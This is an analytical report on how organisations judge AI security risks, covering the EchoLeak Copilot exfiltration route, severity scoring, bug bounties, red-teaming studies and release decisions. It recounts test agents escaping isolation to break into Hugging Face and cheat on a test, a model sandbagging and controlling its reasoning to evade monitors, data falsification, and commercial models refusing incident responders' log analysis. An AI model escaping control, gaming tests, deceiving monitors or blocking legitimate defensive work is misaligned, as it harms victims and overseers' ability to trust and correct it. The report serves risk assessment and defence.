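Copilot couldn't send email on its own, but the data still got out because the program that displayed its answer automatically requested an image whose web address contained the stolen data. A red team that checked only outgoing mail would have missed this leak. For the accountants, the most useful lesson may be that removing the assistant's send function would not block this route, even though it seemed to fully address the tax document attack.

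The firm should therefore respond to EchoLeak by raising its estimate of the chance that a skilled attack succeeds and by testing more ways that data could leak. EchoLeak provides little evidence of how often criminals try such attacks, since the only people known to have used it were researchers.

### Two severity scores for one flaw

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both used CVSS, the scale that Nagaraja and Bahsi applied to their hospital assistant, and agreed that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet without a password.

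According to the entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond the component with the flaw, which CVSS calls a change of scope, and that it could alter some data. NIST, in its own database, judged that neither was true. Under the CVSS formula, the change of scope alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the minor effect on data brings it to 9.3.

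Either answer on scope is defensible, because Copilot reads an employee's mailbox with that employee's access rights, and the mailbox could count as a separate system or as part of Copilot. Microsoft has answered differently for different flaws. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists another Copilot flaw that exposed data, with the same CVSS answers that NIST's database gave EchoLeak. The flaw scored 7.5, but Microsoft rated it Critical on its separate severity scale. A firm that acts only on CVSS scores of 9 or more would have ignored it.

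CVSS does capture how exposed a flaw is and whether it threatens confidential data, but it leaves out much of what matters for a language model:

- As with the hospital assistant, the score hardly reflects how often an attack works.
- The base score is the same for a firm with thousands of tax returns in its mailboxes and one with only lunch invitations. CVSS allows customers to adjust the score for their own circumstances, but they have to do the work.
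- A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon may not expose a private file, alter data or stop a service. CVSS would then give it an impact of zero, and therefore a score of zero.

EPSS estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026, its estimate for EchoLeak was 7.2 per cent, higher than for about 94 per cent of listed flaws. Another Copilot flaw with the same CVSS score of 9.3 had an estimate of only 0.5 per cent, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025). But Microsoft had repaired EchoLeak for every customer about 18 months earlier, so Copilot customers had no reason to act on the 7.2 per cent estimate.

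SSVC replaces the score with questions that lead to a decision. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that EchoLeak had no known exploitation, that an attacker could automate it, and that its technical impact was total. These answers are more informative than a single number, but they don't show what was in the mailbox.

An OWASP project adds features of agents, such as autonomy and tool access, to the CVSS score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company is working with others on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Such a system would be most useful for release decisions if it recorded how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks and how long a tester needed to find it, since Clymer and colleagues' uplift model depends on both.

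### What suppliers reward and what they decline

When a supplier declines to repair a reported flaw, it accepts a risk partly on its customers' behalf. Its bounty rules, which set out which kinds of reports it will pay for, give some idea of the risks it is likely to accept.

Microsoft's Copilot bounty usually pays nothing for flaws that are already public or for prompt injections that affect only the attacker. The second exclusion is sensible because those injections harm no one else. Microsoft also usually excludes types of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". This may save it from paying repeatedly for the same problem, but it gives researchers less reason to look for new examples while customers are still exposed.

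Around the start of 2026, the engineer John Russell publicised four Copilot issues that Microsoft had refused to treat as vulnerabilities. They included ways to expose the system prompt (the assistant's standing instructions), bypass a restriction on file uploads, and run commands in Copilot's isolated workspace. HackingPassion reports that Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". TecnetOne says Microsoft judged them under its official criteria.

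Microsoft's position is reasonable if the commands can't leave the workspace and the prompt contains no secrets, but what the prompt contains is partly up to the customer. If the accountants put a password or a client's name in their standing instructions, a leak that Microsoft considers harmless could harm them. They should treat a declined report as notice of something the supplier doesn't promise to protect, and check whether their own set-up relies on that protection.

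Other companies draw a similar line between security flaws and unwanted text. In October 2025 Google opened a bounty for attacks that make its AI products act against a user or leak the user's data. Google asks people to report offensive or otherwise harmful text through ordinary product feedback. OpenAI's original 2023 bounty rules excluded jailbreaks because they are not separate bugs that an engineer can fix directly. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a bug bounty and a separate form for reporting unexpected model behaviour.

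OpenAI and Anthropic make an exception for some jailbreaks. In 2025 each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeated its safeguards in areas such as biological weapons. Those safeguards help justify releasing the model, so a jailbreak that defeats them can undermine the release decision, unlike one that only produces swearing.

### How many findings get repaired

Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, reported in 2025 that its customers had repaired only 21 per cent of the serious findings in their language model applications, compared with 69 per cent of serious findings of all kinds. Cobalt benefits when companies worry about unrepaired flaws, and its customers may not be typical, since they chose to pay for a test. Still, the gap is large, and both figures come from the same company's tests.

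The 21 per cent figure doesn't show what happened to the unrepaired findings. An insurer might leave a prompt injection unrepaired but cut off the chatbot's access to customer files, which could be a good decision. Another company might have lost the report. Both findings would count as unrepaired, so a useful record would also show which findings have a compensating control, a signed acceptance, or neither.

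Repair times can mislead too. Suppose a firm has repaired 21 of its 100 serious findings and reports that their median repair time was 20 days. The figure is accurate, but it leaves out the 79 findings that are still open. The firm should report the share of all findings that it repaired within 30, 90 and 180 days of discovery.

Copilot's history suggests that suppliers can take months to repair a flaw even when they accept the report. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw, also involving a malicious email and a search of the user's inbox, that a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft repaired in July. The security company Varonis reported another flaw, Reprompt, in August 2025, and Microsoft repaired it on 13 January 2026, according to uinat. These two repairs and the one for EchoLeak each took about five months. These well-publicised cases may have been unusually difficult,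 but a firm that accepts a risk "until the supplier fixes it" should probably expect to carry it for months.

The similar flaws also show that a repair may block one attack route and leave others open. Microsoft (2025) calls this type of attack "challenging to mitigate".

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards, as is usual in capability tests, and relied on isolation to keep the test safe. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service that had some internet access.

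The isolation failed when agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and reached the internet, where they looked for ways to cheat on the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

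OpenAI had received several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the package service as a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
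| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed known routes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the test that day and connected it to Hugging Face the next |

OpenAI resumed the test on 7 July after repairing the flaws it knew about, but the test was safe only if the agents could find no others. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Repairing a flaw was weak evidence that the isolation would hold, for the same reason that blocking one injection is weak evidence that the next will be blocked.

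Hugging Face detected the intrusion and published its account on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the changes that followed the incident, other than pauses in training. OpenAI put high-risk work in stronger isolation and added network controls meant to stop one compromised service from opening a path to the internet. It also required monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Its existing monitors did not cover the July test.

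### Would the normal safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI later tested how the safeguards on its public products would have handled the incident. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. An automatic reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

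The technical report of 26 August presents these results as evidence that the safeguards would have detected the incident. Six days later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it believed that the safeguards "would have prevented" it. This is a much stronger claim, because detecting an incident does not guarantee that anyone will stop it. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity, but the people who investigated it let the test continue.

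Replaying old runs also can't show what a model would have done after a safeguard blocked it. These agents were unusually persistent and might have tried another route. By then OpenAI knew what to look for, unlike the staff on duty in June. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale. If 500 out of 1,000 agents would have attacked an outside system, five still would after that reduction, and in July agents could share whatever they found.

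The safeguards might have prevented the incident, but partly by blocking the test itself, because they include filters that block dangerous hacking requests and ExploitGym consists of such requests. The retrospective results are therefore useful evidence about OpenAI's public products, but weaker evidence that OpenAI can safely run the next test with those filters off.

OpenAI also built a new test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with tempting targets placed around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access the targets in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. This suggests that Astra's training helped in situations like this one. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs, and the result is weaker evidence about temptations that OpenAI hasn't thought of.

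Outsiders have not confirmed the claim about prevention. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days that researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. Checking OpenAI's report and its planned repairs was outside the scope of their work.

The incident also showed that safeguards can hinder people responding to an attack, a problem that a test before release could easily miss. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but they refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The company had to use GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. A developer that counts wrongly refused requests should include some from people responding to an attack.

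### Why an absence of incidents is weak evidence

The accountants might find no public cases of email assistants leaking tax returns. Whether that means their 5 per cent estimate was too high depends on how many leaks people would notice and report.

Suppose N firms use similar assistants for a year, and people notice and report a share q of all leaks. If there are no reports, and the leaks are independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly number of leaks per firm is about

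3 / (N × q)

With 1,000 firms and perfect reporting, the bound is 0.3 per cent, well below the accountants' estimate. But if firms notice one leak in ten and report one in five of those, q is 2 per cent and the bound rises to 15 per cent. At that reporting rate, an average of 5 leaks a year per 100 firms would produce about one public report a year, and none in more than a third of years.

A value of q that low is plausible for some attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked every time in the researchers' tests. The attack sent the stolen data out from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's own security logs might have no record of it. A firm that does notice a leak may prefer not to disclose it, and the law requires reporting only in some cases.

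AI developers may be slow to disclose incidents too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Early accounts can be incomplete. OpenAI (2026) first described the incident on 21 July. A week later it added that the models had used accounts on four other services, and in August it published warnings from as early as May.

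Entries in public databases can also misdescribe an incident or its severity. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024), an entry in an incident monitor, describes a "realized" attack, although it was researchers who had found the flaws. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) calls another flaw critical, but Microsoft had scored it 8.8, or high, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. The number of such entries therefore reflects researchers' activity and press coverage as well as harm.

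Surveys can err in the opposite direction. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that 88 per cent of organisations in a survey by the software company AvePoint had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. That figure means little unless we know what counted as an incident. It is also a share of organisations, so it doesn't show the number of incidents per million emails or tasks. One in five of the organisations couldn't say whether their staff used unauthorised AI tools, which makes it doubtful that they knew about all their incidents.

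### Triggers for review

A firm has much better data on its own system, where it can count blocked attacks and the number of emails the assistant reads. It should decide in advance what would make it reconsider, because on the day there will usually be a reason to carry on. The accountants might use these triggers, with invented figures:

| What the firm measures | Level that reopens the decision | First step |
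|---|---|---|
| Client documents that reach an unapproved address | One | Disconnect the assistant from client files the same day |
| Hostile emails that the filter blocks in a week | Ten, when four is normal | Have the red team examine them |
| Planted errors that staff approve | Six out of 30 | Ask for fewer approvals and show clearer warnings |
| Time since the supplier accepted a serious report | 60 days without a repair | Switch off the affected function |
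| Published flaws or declined reports about a function in use | One | Try the attack on the firm's own set-up within five working days |
| Missing activity logs | 24 hours | Suspend the assistant until logging works |

A trigger must be sensitive enough to catch a real change without going off every week. If the filter blocks an average of four hostile emails a week, and they arrive independently, ordinary variation would produce a week with ten or more about once every two and a half years. If the average doubled to eight, the firm would take about three and a half weeks on average to see such a week. A single campaign can send many emails at once, so the firm should adjust the trigger level after a few months of real data.

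On 27 June, OpenAI staff investigated, decided that stopping the test was unnecessary, and let it run. Under OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being called that the alert is false.

The 30 minutes start when OpenAI calls the staff, which it aims to do within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting a problem. The whole process could therefore take an hour, even if the monitors detect the problem immediately. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents spent days inside Hugging Face's systems, but it is too slow for an assistant that can email a client archive in seconds. The accountants need the mail server to block that email automatically, and can use the alert to decide whether to switch the assistant back on.

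## Surveys and interviews: how organisations use test results in practice

The accountants' triggers will protect clients only if someone at the firm sees the numbers and acts on them. Researchers have begun asking people who test language models and people who receive the results what happens after a test. Interviews can reveal why a company ignored a result, but not how often companies do so. Surveys can count organisations, but they mostly record stated policies rather than decisions.

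### The people who build the tests

Many attack tests use public datasets of hostile prompts, so choices made in compiling a dataset affect other people's risk decisions. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse these datasets. They found 107 suitable people by searching Hugging Face and the research site Papers with Code, and invited 76, starting with those whose datasets had the most downloads, endorsements and citations. They read each participant's published work before the interview so they could ask about particular decisions instead of general habits.

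Twenty of the 22 participants saw red teaming as a search through all possible prompts for the ones that work. They cared most about the attack success rate and how many different attacks they covered. Nineteen tested single exchanges, not conversations. None had worked on red teaming with a specialist from outside computer science.

People who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm. Others relied on their own judgement. One participant, who was building a test of social stigmas, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the US.

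Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners tend to overlook the context in which people will use a model, the type of interaction, and who might be harmed. This makes published results hard to apply to a particular deployment. For example, a dataset might contain hundreds of requests for bomb-making instructions but no email asking for a client's tax return. An accounting firm could learn very little about leaks from a low attack success rate on that dataset. One participant, however, asked what the application was for before choosing the data.

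One participant removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. Two teams could therefore both report a HarmBench score after testing different prompts.

Fifteen of the participants were PhD students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. The study also excluded work on security exploits and code generation. It provides good evidence of how researchers build tests for harmful text, weaker evidence of how a security team would attack an email assistant, and little evidence of what managers do with the results.

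### Testing after the product is built

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including company employees, contractors, a product manager and university researchers. Eleven described testing that began after the software had been built, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding can require expensive changes and delay the launch. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the defenders ought to win.

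Another contractor's team tested a weather prediction system, got into its back end and paused the sensors linked to it. The team also made the system produce false disaster warnings. The finding reached managers with authority, who at first thought the warnings might work as social media promotion but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. According to the tester, the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. This is one tester's account, and the managers may have had reasons the tester didn't know about.

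The red teams often had little standing. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Some testers worked from lists of banned terms, which don't test whether a chatbot will leak the files it can read. One list, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, had four to five thousand entries.

An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst offender. A company with that goal has a reason to test only until it looks slightly better than one other company.

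More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and the researchers recruited some through other participants. The interviews therefore can't show how common such pressure is in China or elsewhere. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) does describe a milder form of this pressure as normal in the industry, where red teaming competes for time within release cycles. Companies also increasingly share the work among policy analysts, product managers and others who may know little about attack methods.

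### A score without a plan

Companies that build products on another developer's model often don't know what to do with a bad test result. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on such products, in fields from healthcare to law, for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026). Most of the interviewees' tests measured quality rather than security. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements.

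Part of the difficulty is technical, because a poor answer may come from the prompt, the model, its settings, the document search, or several of these together. One team agreed with a tester that its chatbot sounded patronising, but couldn't tell from the comment whether to change the chatbot's tone, the length of its answers or something else.

In other cases, nobody had decided which result would be bad enough to act on. A participant at a large software company asked colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness, which measures whether the source documents support the answers. The best reply was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product. Another participant described how colleagues react to problems found late in development: "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." By NIST's reasoning,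 that company has accepted the risk, even though nobody has formally signed off on it.

Security findings may be easier to act on. If the email assistant sends a tax return to a stranger, the accountants can block outside addresses without knowing why the model obeyed the hidden instruction. A general jailbreak rate, like the groundedness score, doesn't point to a particular repair. Still, the low repair rate in Cobalt's penetration tests suggests that security teams have trouble too.

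One participant solved the problem by linking every test to a written requirement, so a failed test immediately showed which requirement the product had broken. The accountants could do this with their rule that no client document leaves the firm without an employee's approval.

Lack of money is probably not the main cause. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3 per cent had proper evaluation mechanisms.

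### From 37 to 64 per cent

The World Economic Forum asks senior security staff and other leaders about AI in its yearly cybersecurity survey. In its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), 37 per cent of respondents reported having a process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment. *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) put the share of organisations with such a process at 64 per cent.

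| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | 2 September – 11 October 2024 | 25 August – 1 October 2025 |
| Qualified respondents | 321 | 804 |
| Have a process to assess AI tools before deployment | 37% | 64% |
| Review tools periodically | – | 40% |
| Assess tools once | – | 24% |

If both samples were random, chance could explain a difference of about six percentage points, far less than the 27 observed. But people choose whether to answer a survey, and those with a security programme to describe may be keener to do so. Suppose organisations with a process are k times as likely to answer as those without one. If m is the share in the survey that has a process, the true share p is

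p = m / (m + k(1 − m))

With k at 2 in both years, the true share would have risen from about 23 to 47 per cent. It would still have doubled, so a constant bias affects the level much more than the trend. Bias could explain the whole increase only if k rose from 1 to about 3 in a single year. That seems unlikely, although the 2026 sample was two and a half times as large and may have included quite different organisations.

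The 64 per cent also includes organisations that assess a tool only once, and their results may no longer apply to the model in use by the end of the year. For a firm whose supplier updates its model often, the 40 per cent with periodic reviews is the more relevant figure.

The survey figures show whether an organisation has a process, but not who approves a tool or whether an assessment has ever stopped one. The company that wouldn't say what it would do about a score of 0.5 might truthfully count itself among the 64 per cent. World Economic Forum figures show that 316 of the 804 respondents were chief information security officers, who may have had reason to be generous because they were partly describing their own work. A process also covers only the tools an organisation knows about, and AvePoint's survey suggests that these may not be all the tools in use.

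The consultancy BCG surveyed security chiefs in March 2026 with the research firm GLG, and reports that most organisations had adopted only minimal security controls specific to AI. That result covers only 70 of the 302 respondents, and BCG sells advice to companies that want to improve. The result is less encouraging than the WEF's but compatible with it, because a company can assess a tool carefully and then do little about what it finds.

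### Singapore pairs deployers with testers

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to give deployers better evidence from outside testers. According to IMDA, the pilot paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that the applications were already in use, so the results could help a deployer decide whether to change or keep a system, but came too late for the decision to launch it.

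Damazo-Santos (2025) reports in *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses* that one of the pilot's main lessons was that testing an application is very different from testing the model inside it. Human experts also proved essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to an article published by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. Both lessons support Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' criticism of tests that ignore context. For example, an outside tester who knows how to hide an instruction in an email may still need an accountant to identify which documents would do the most damage if they leaked.

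The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* dates the release of the findings and 17 case studies to 29 May 2025, less than four months after the launch. This shows that outside testing of real applications is practical in a range of industries. But the deployers were willing participants, and the organisers wanted to encourage testing. Every deployer had a tester, so the pilot can't show whether deployers made better decisions than they would have made without one.

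The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes a follow-up starter kit of voluntary guidelines, initially covering false statements, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that a successor that appears to be permanent, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 to connect deployers with testers and let them use shared benchmarks. These benchmarks should make results easier to compare, but the accountants would still have to decide how many leaks in 300 attempts are too many.

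### From the report to the signature

More organisations now say in surveys that they have a process, but interviewees often said that nothing was done with the test results. Both could be true of the same company, so the surveys and interviews conflict less than they first appear to.

There is more disagreement about the remedy. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues want tests that reflect particular settings and users, and the Singapore pilot supports this. But van der Maden and colleagues' participants already tested whole products for particular uses, and nearly all of them still had trouble acting on the results. More realistic tests therefore seem useful but insufficient unless someone also decides beforehand what to do about a bad result. Even that may not help at a company like the one with the weather system, where managers apparently understood the finding and didn't want to hear more.

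No published study seems to have followed a security finding from the tester's report to the signature of the person who accepted the risk. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) comes fairly close, as it showed audit records to four e-commerce practitioners and asked what evidence they would need before acting. *WeAudit* (2025) asked ten practitioners whether they would use audit reports written by ordinary users. In both studies the records came from the researchers' own experiments, so no participant had to delay a real launch or explain the delay to a manager.

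*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes that the decision-maker write a personal statement showing that they understand the safety argument well enough to decide. A team of four tested whether this method was workable in an imagined case, with no real product or career at stake. In the case, a company called RobotCorp wanted to build on another developer's model and reuse part of its safety argument.

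Research on audits has a similar gap. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits that examine how AI is integrated into larger systems and found that over 66 per cent were concepts or proposals. More than half of the documents didn't specify the auditor's role.

Confidentiality is probably the main obstacle to this research, since companies rarely let outsiders watch their red teams or read their risk registers. US federal agencies would be a good place to start, because their authorisation records link assessors' findings to an official's decision. A researcher with access could count how many findings were repaired, accepted or left without a decision. The accountants could do the same with their own last 50 findings in an afternoon, by checking whether each has a completed repair or the name of someone who accepted the risk.

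## Case reports: release decisions and the evidence behind them

Companies seldom let outsiders watch them make risk decisions, but frontier model developers publish accounts of some of theirs. Readers can use these accounts to check which steps of the argument have public supporting evidence. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra is among the most detailed.

### GPT-6 Astra: the evidence of danger

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect ExploitBench score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, but warns that memory may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used it to run its own code. OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this test, Astra ran its own code far more often than its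 predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. These discoveries are better evidence of skill than the perfect score because memory can't explain them.

OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They could supervise but not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the public version's protections. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. In outside tests by Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with Sol's 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

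Both ways of reaching a Critical rating involve hardened systems, so the threshold depends partly on what "hardened" means. Irregular's result leaves some room to doubt that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical, which seems right given the browser trial and the consequences of rating it too low.

### The safeguards and the 91.5 per cent

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers to catch what the training missed. Accounts that look risky get stricter refusals. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the launch version as limited to defensive tasks such as secure code review, with exploit creation blocked. In OpenAI's tests, this version completed 2.4 per cent of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is an exploit written to show that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access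 for verified defenders, Astra completed 92 per cent.

The restriction hinders defenders without that access. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction would block some legitimate work and that the safeguards might also interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

As its evidence of resistance to misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of 88.4 to 94.4 and 53.9 to 64.1, so chance can't explain the gap. The choice of prompts could explain some of it, because attacker models wrote them to jailbreak earlier GPT models, which puts Sol at a disadvantage. A new model that had different weak spots but was no more robust overall would also have beaten Sol on this test.

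Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, which implies that Astra may have been trained against the attackers behind the other half. If Astra refused every prompt in that other half, it refused 83 per cent of those from the held-out attacker, which is still a large improvement. The test also left out the classifiers, so the finished product should do better than either the overall refusal rate or the 83 per cent.

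A second set of safeguards covers harm that the model causes without being asked to. A monitor reads Astra's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, and can pause a conversation. The monitor runs at the same time as the model, so a harmful action may finish before the monitor reacts. For some requests through OpenAI's API, it can raise an alert but can't stop the conversation automatically.

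### The risk that OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, states that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in tests, it did so without being caught.

According to the system card, OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. When told to think about anything except a quiz question, Astra described a sunlit desk in its reasoning and then answered correctly. A model that can control its reasoning in this way could leave out what a monitor needs to see. In sabotage tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and it sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority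 alert that pages security staff.

However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard problem inside unrelated text, so sabotage that takes a lot of thought should still leave traces. Monitors with access to Astra's actions as well as its reasoning also did much better.

OpenAI released the model anyway because its results had improved on alignment tests, which check whether a model respects the limits set by its users and developer. In one test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models. Its monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol.

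The difficulty is that the monitor relies partly on the chain of thought, which has become less informative. If the monitor catches a share r of Astra's violations and a share s of Sol's, the true numbers are 34/r and 73/s. They are equal when

r/s = 34/73 ≈ 0.47

The whole improvement would therefore disappear if the monitor caught Astra's violations less than half as often as Sol's. A drop that large seems unlikely for conspicuous violations like deleting stored data, because in OpenAI's separate tests a monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. It seems more plausible for subtle violations.

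Outside testers were more cautious about what good behaviour in a test proves. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in up to half of the samples, and Apollo had three days for testing. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500.

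### From the figures to "sufficiently"

OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks after its August warning. On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", while still describing a new wave of red teaming as under way. The model went on general release two days later.

The public evidence supports part of that conclusion. It shows that Astra refuses more jailbreaks than Sol did and that an ordinary user will rarely get a working exploit out of it. It doesn't show that the risk fell, because a successful jailbreak of Astra can do more damage than one of Sol.

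A crude calculation shows how much is missing. Astra let through 8.5 per cent of the jailbreak prompts and Sol 41 per cent. On Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test of attacks on components such as file readers and network gateways, Astra solved ten of 22 challenges and Sol solved one. Multiplying the share of prompts let through by the share of challenges solved gives an index of how often an attacker gets past the refusals and then gets something useful:

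| Capability test | Sol | Astra | Change in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | 41% × 1/22 = 1.9% | 8.5% × 10/22 = 3.9% | Doubles |
| Irregular's challenges | 41% × 34/226 = 6.2% | 8.5% × 86/226 = 3.2% | Halves |

The index leaves out classifiers and account bans, so neither row estimates the real risk. But the direction of the result depends on the capability test used, and OpenAI's comparison of refusal rates can't establish that direction.

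Red teaming of the whole product would be better evidence. Four private companies attacked Astra with its safeguards on and could see which layer had blocked them. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches, which could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI reports that part of this work used 200,000 GPU-hours. That figure measures effort, but Clymer and colleagues' safety case would need a measure of how long a skilled attacker takes to get through.

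OpenAI also considered three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of the financial system that costs billions. For each, it assessed whether Astra reduces the skill, time or money an attacker needs. The public card doesn't give the size of the reduction or the size at which OpenAI would have stopped the release.

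Those details may be in the internal report that the card's safeguards section summarises. The report informed the leadership's decision, and OpenAI keeps it private in part because it could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but a much weaker one for withholding a rough range for the hours needed to find one. On monitoring, OpenAI similarly withholds detail, promising not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without saying what the limit is.

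Later events added more evidence about Astra's skill than about its safeguards. The clearest example was AISI's Zero Energy test, which ran with the safeguards off. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to stress that the absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. On 29 September it added an appendix for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent has more chances to do something unauthorised than a model that answers questions, so the new product was a reason to review the September decision.

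### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released a second model with a Critical rating, but this time not to the public. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes while staying within the scope that researchers set.

Most of the evidence of GPT-6 Cyber's skill comes from OpenAI itself. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them for 166 with the same tools. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. The Firefox result is the most convincing because Mozilla could judge the flaws itself and released fixes.

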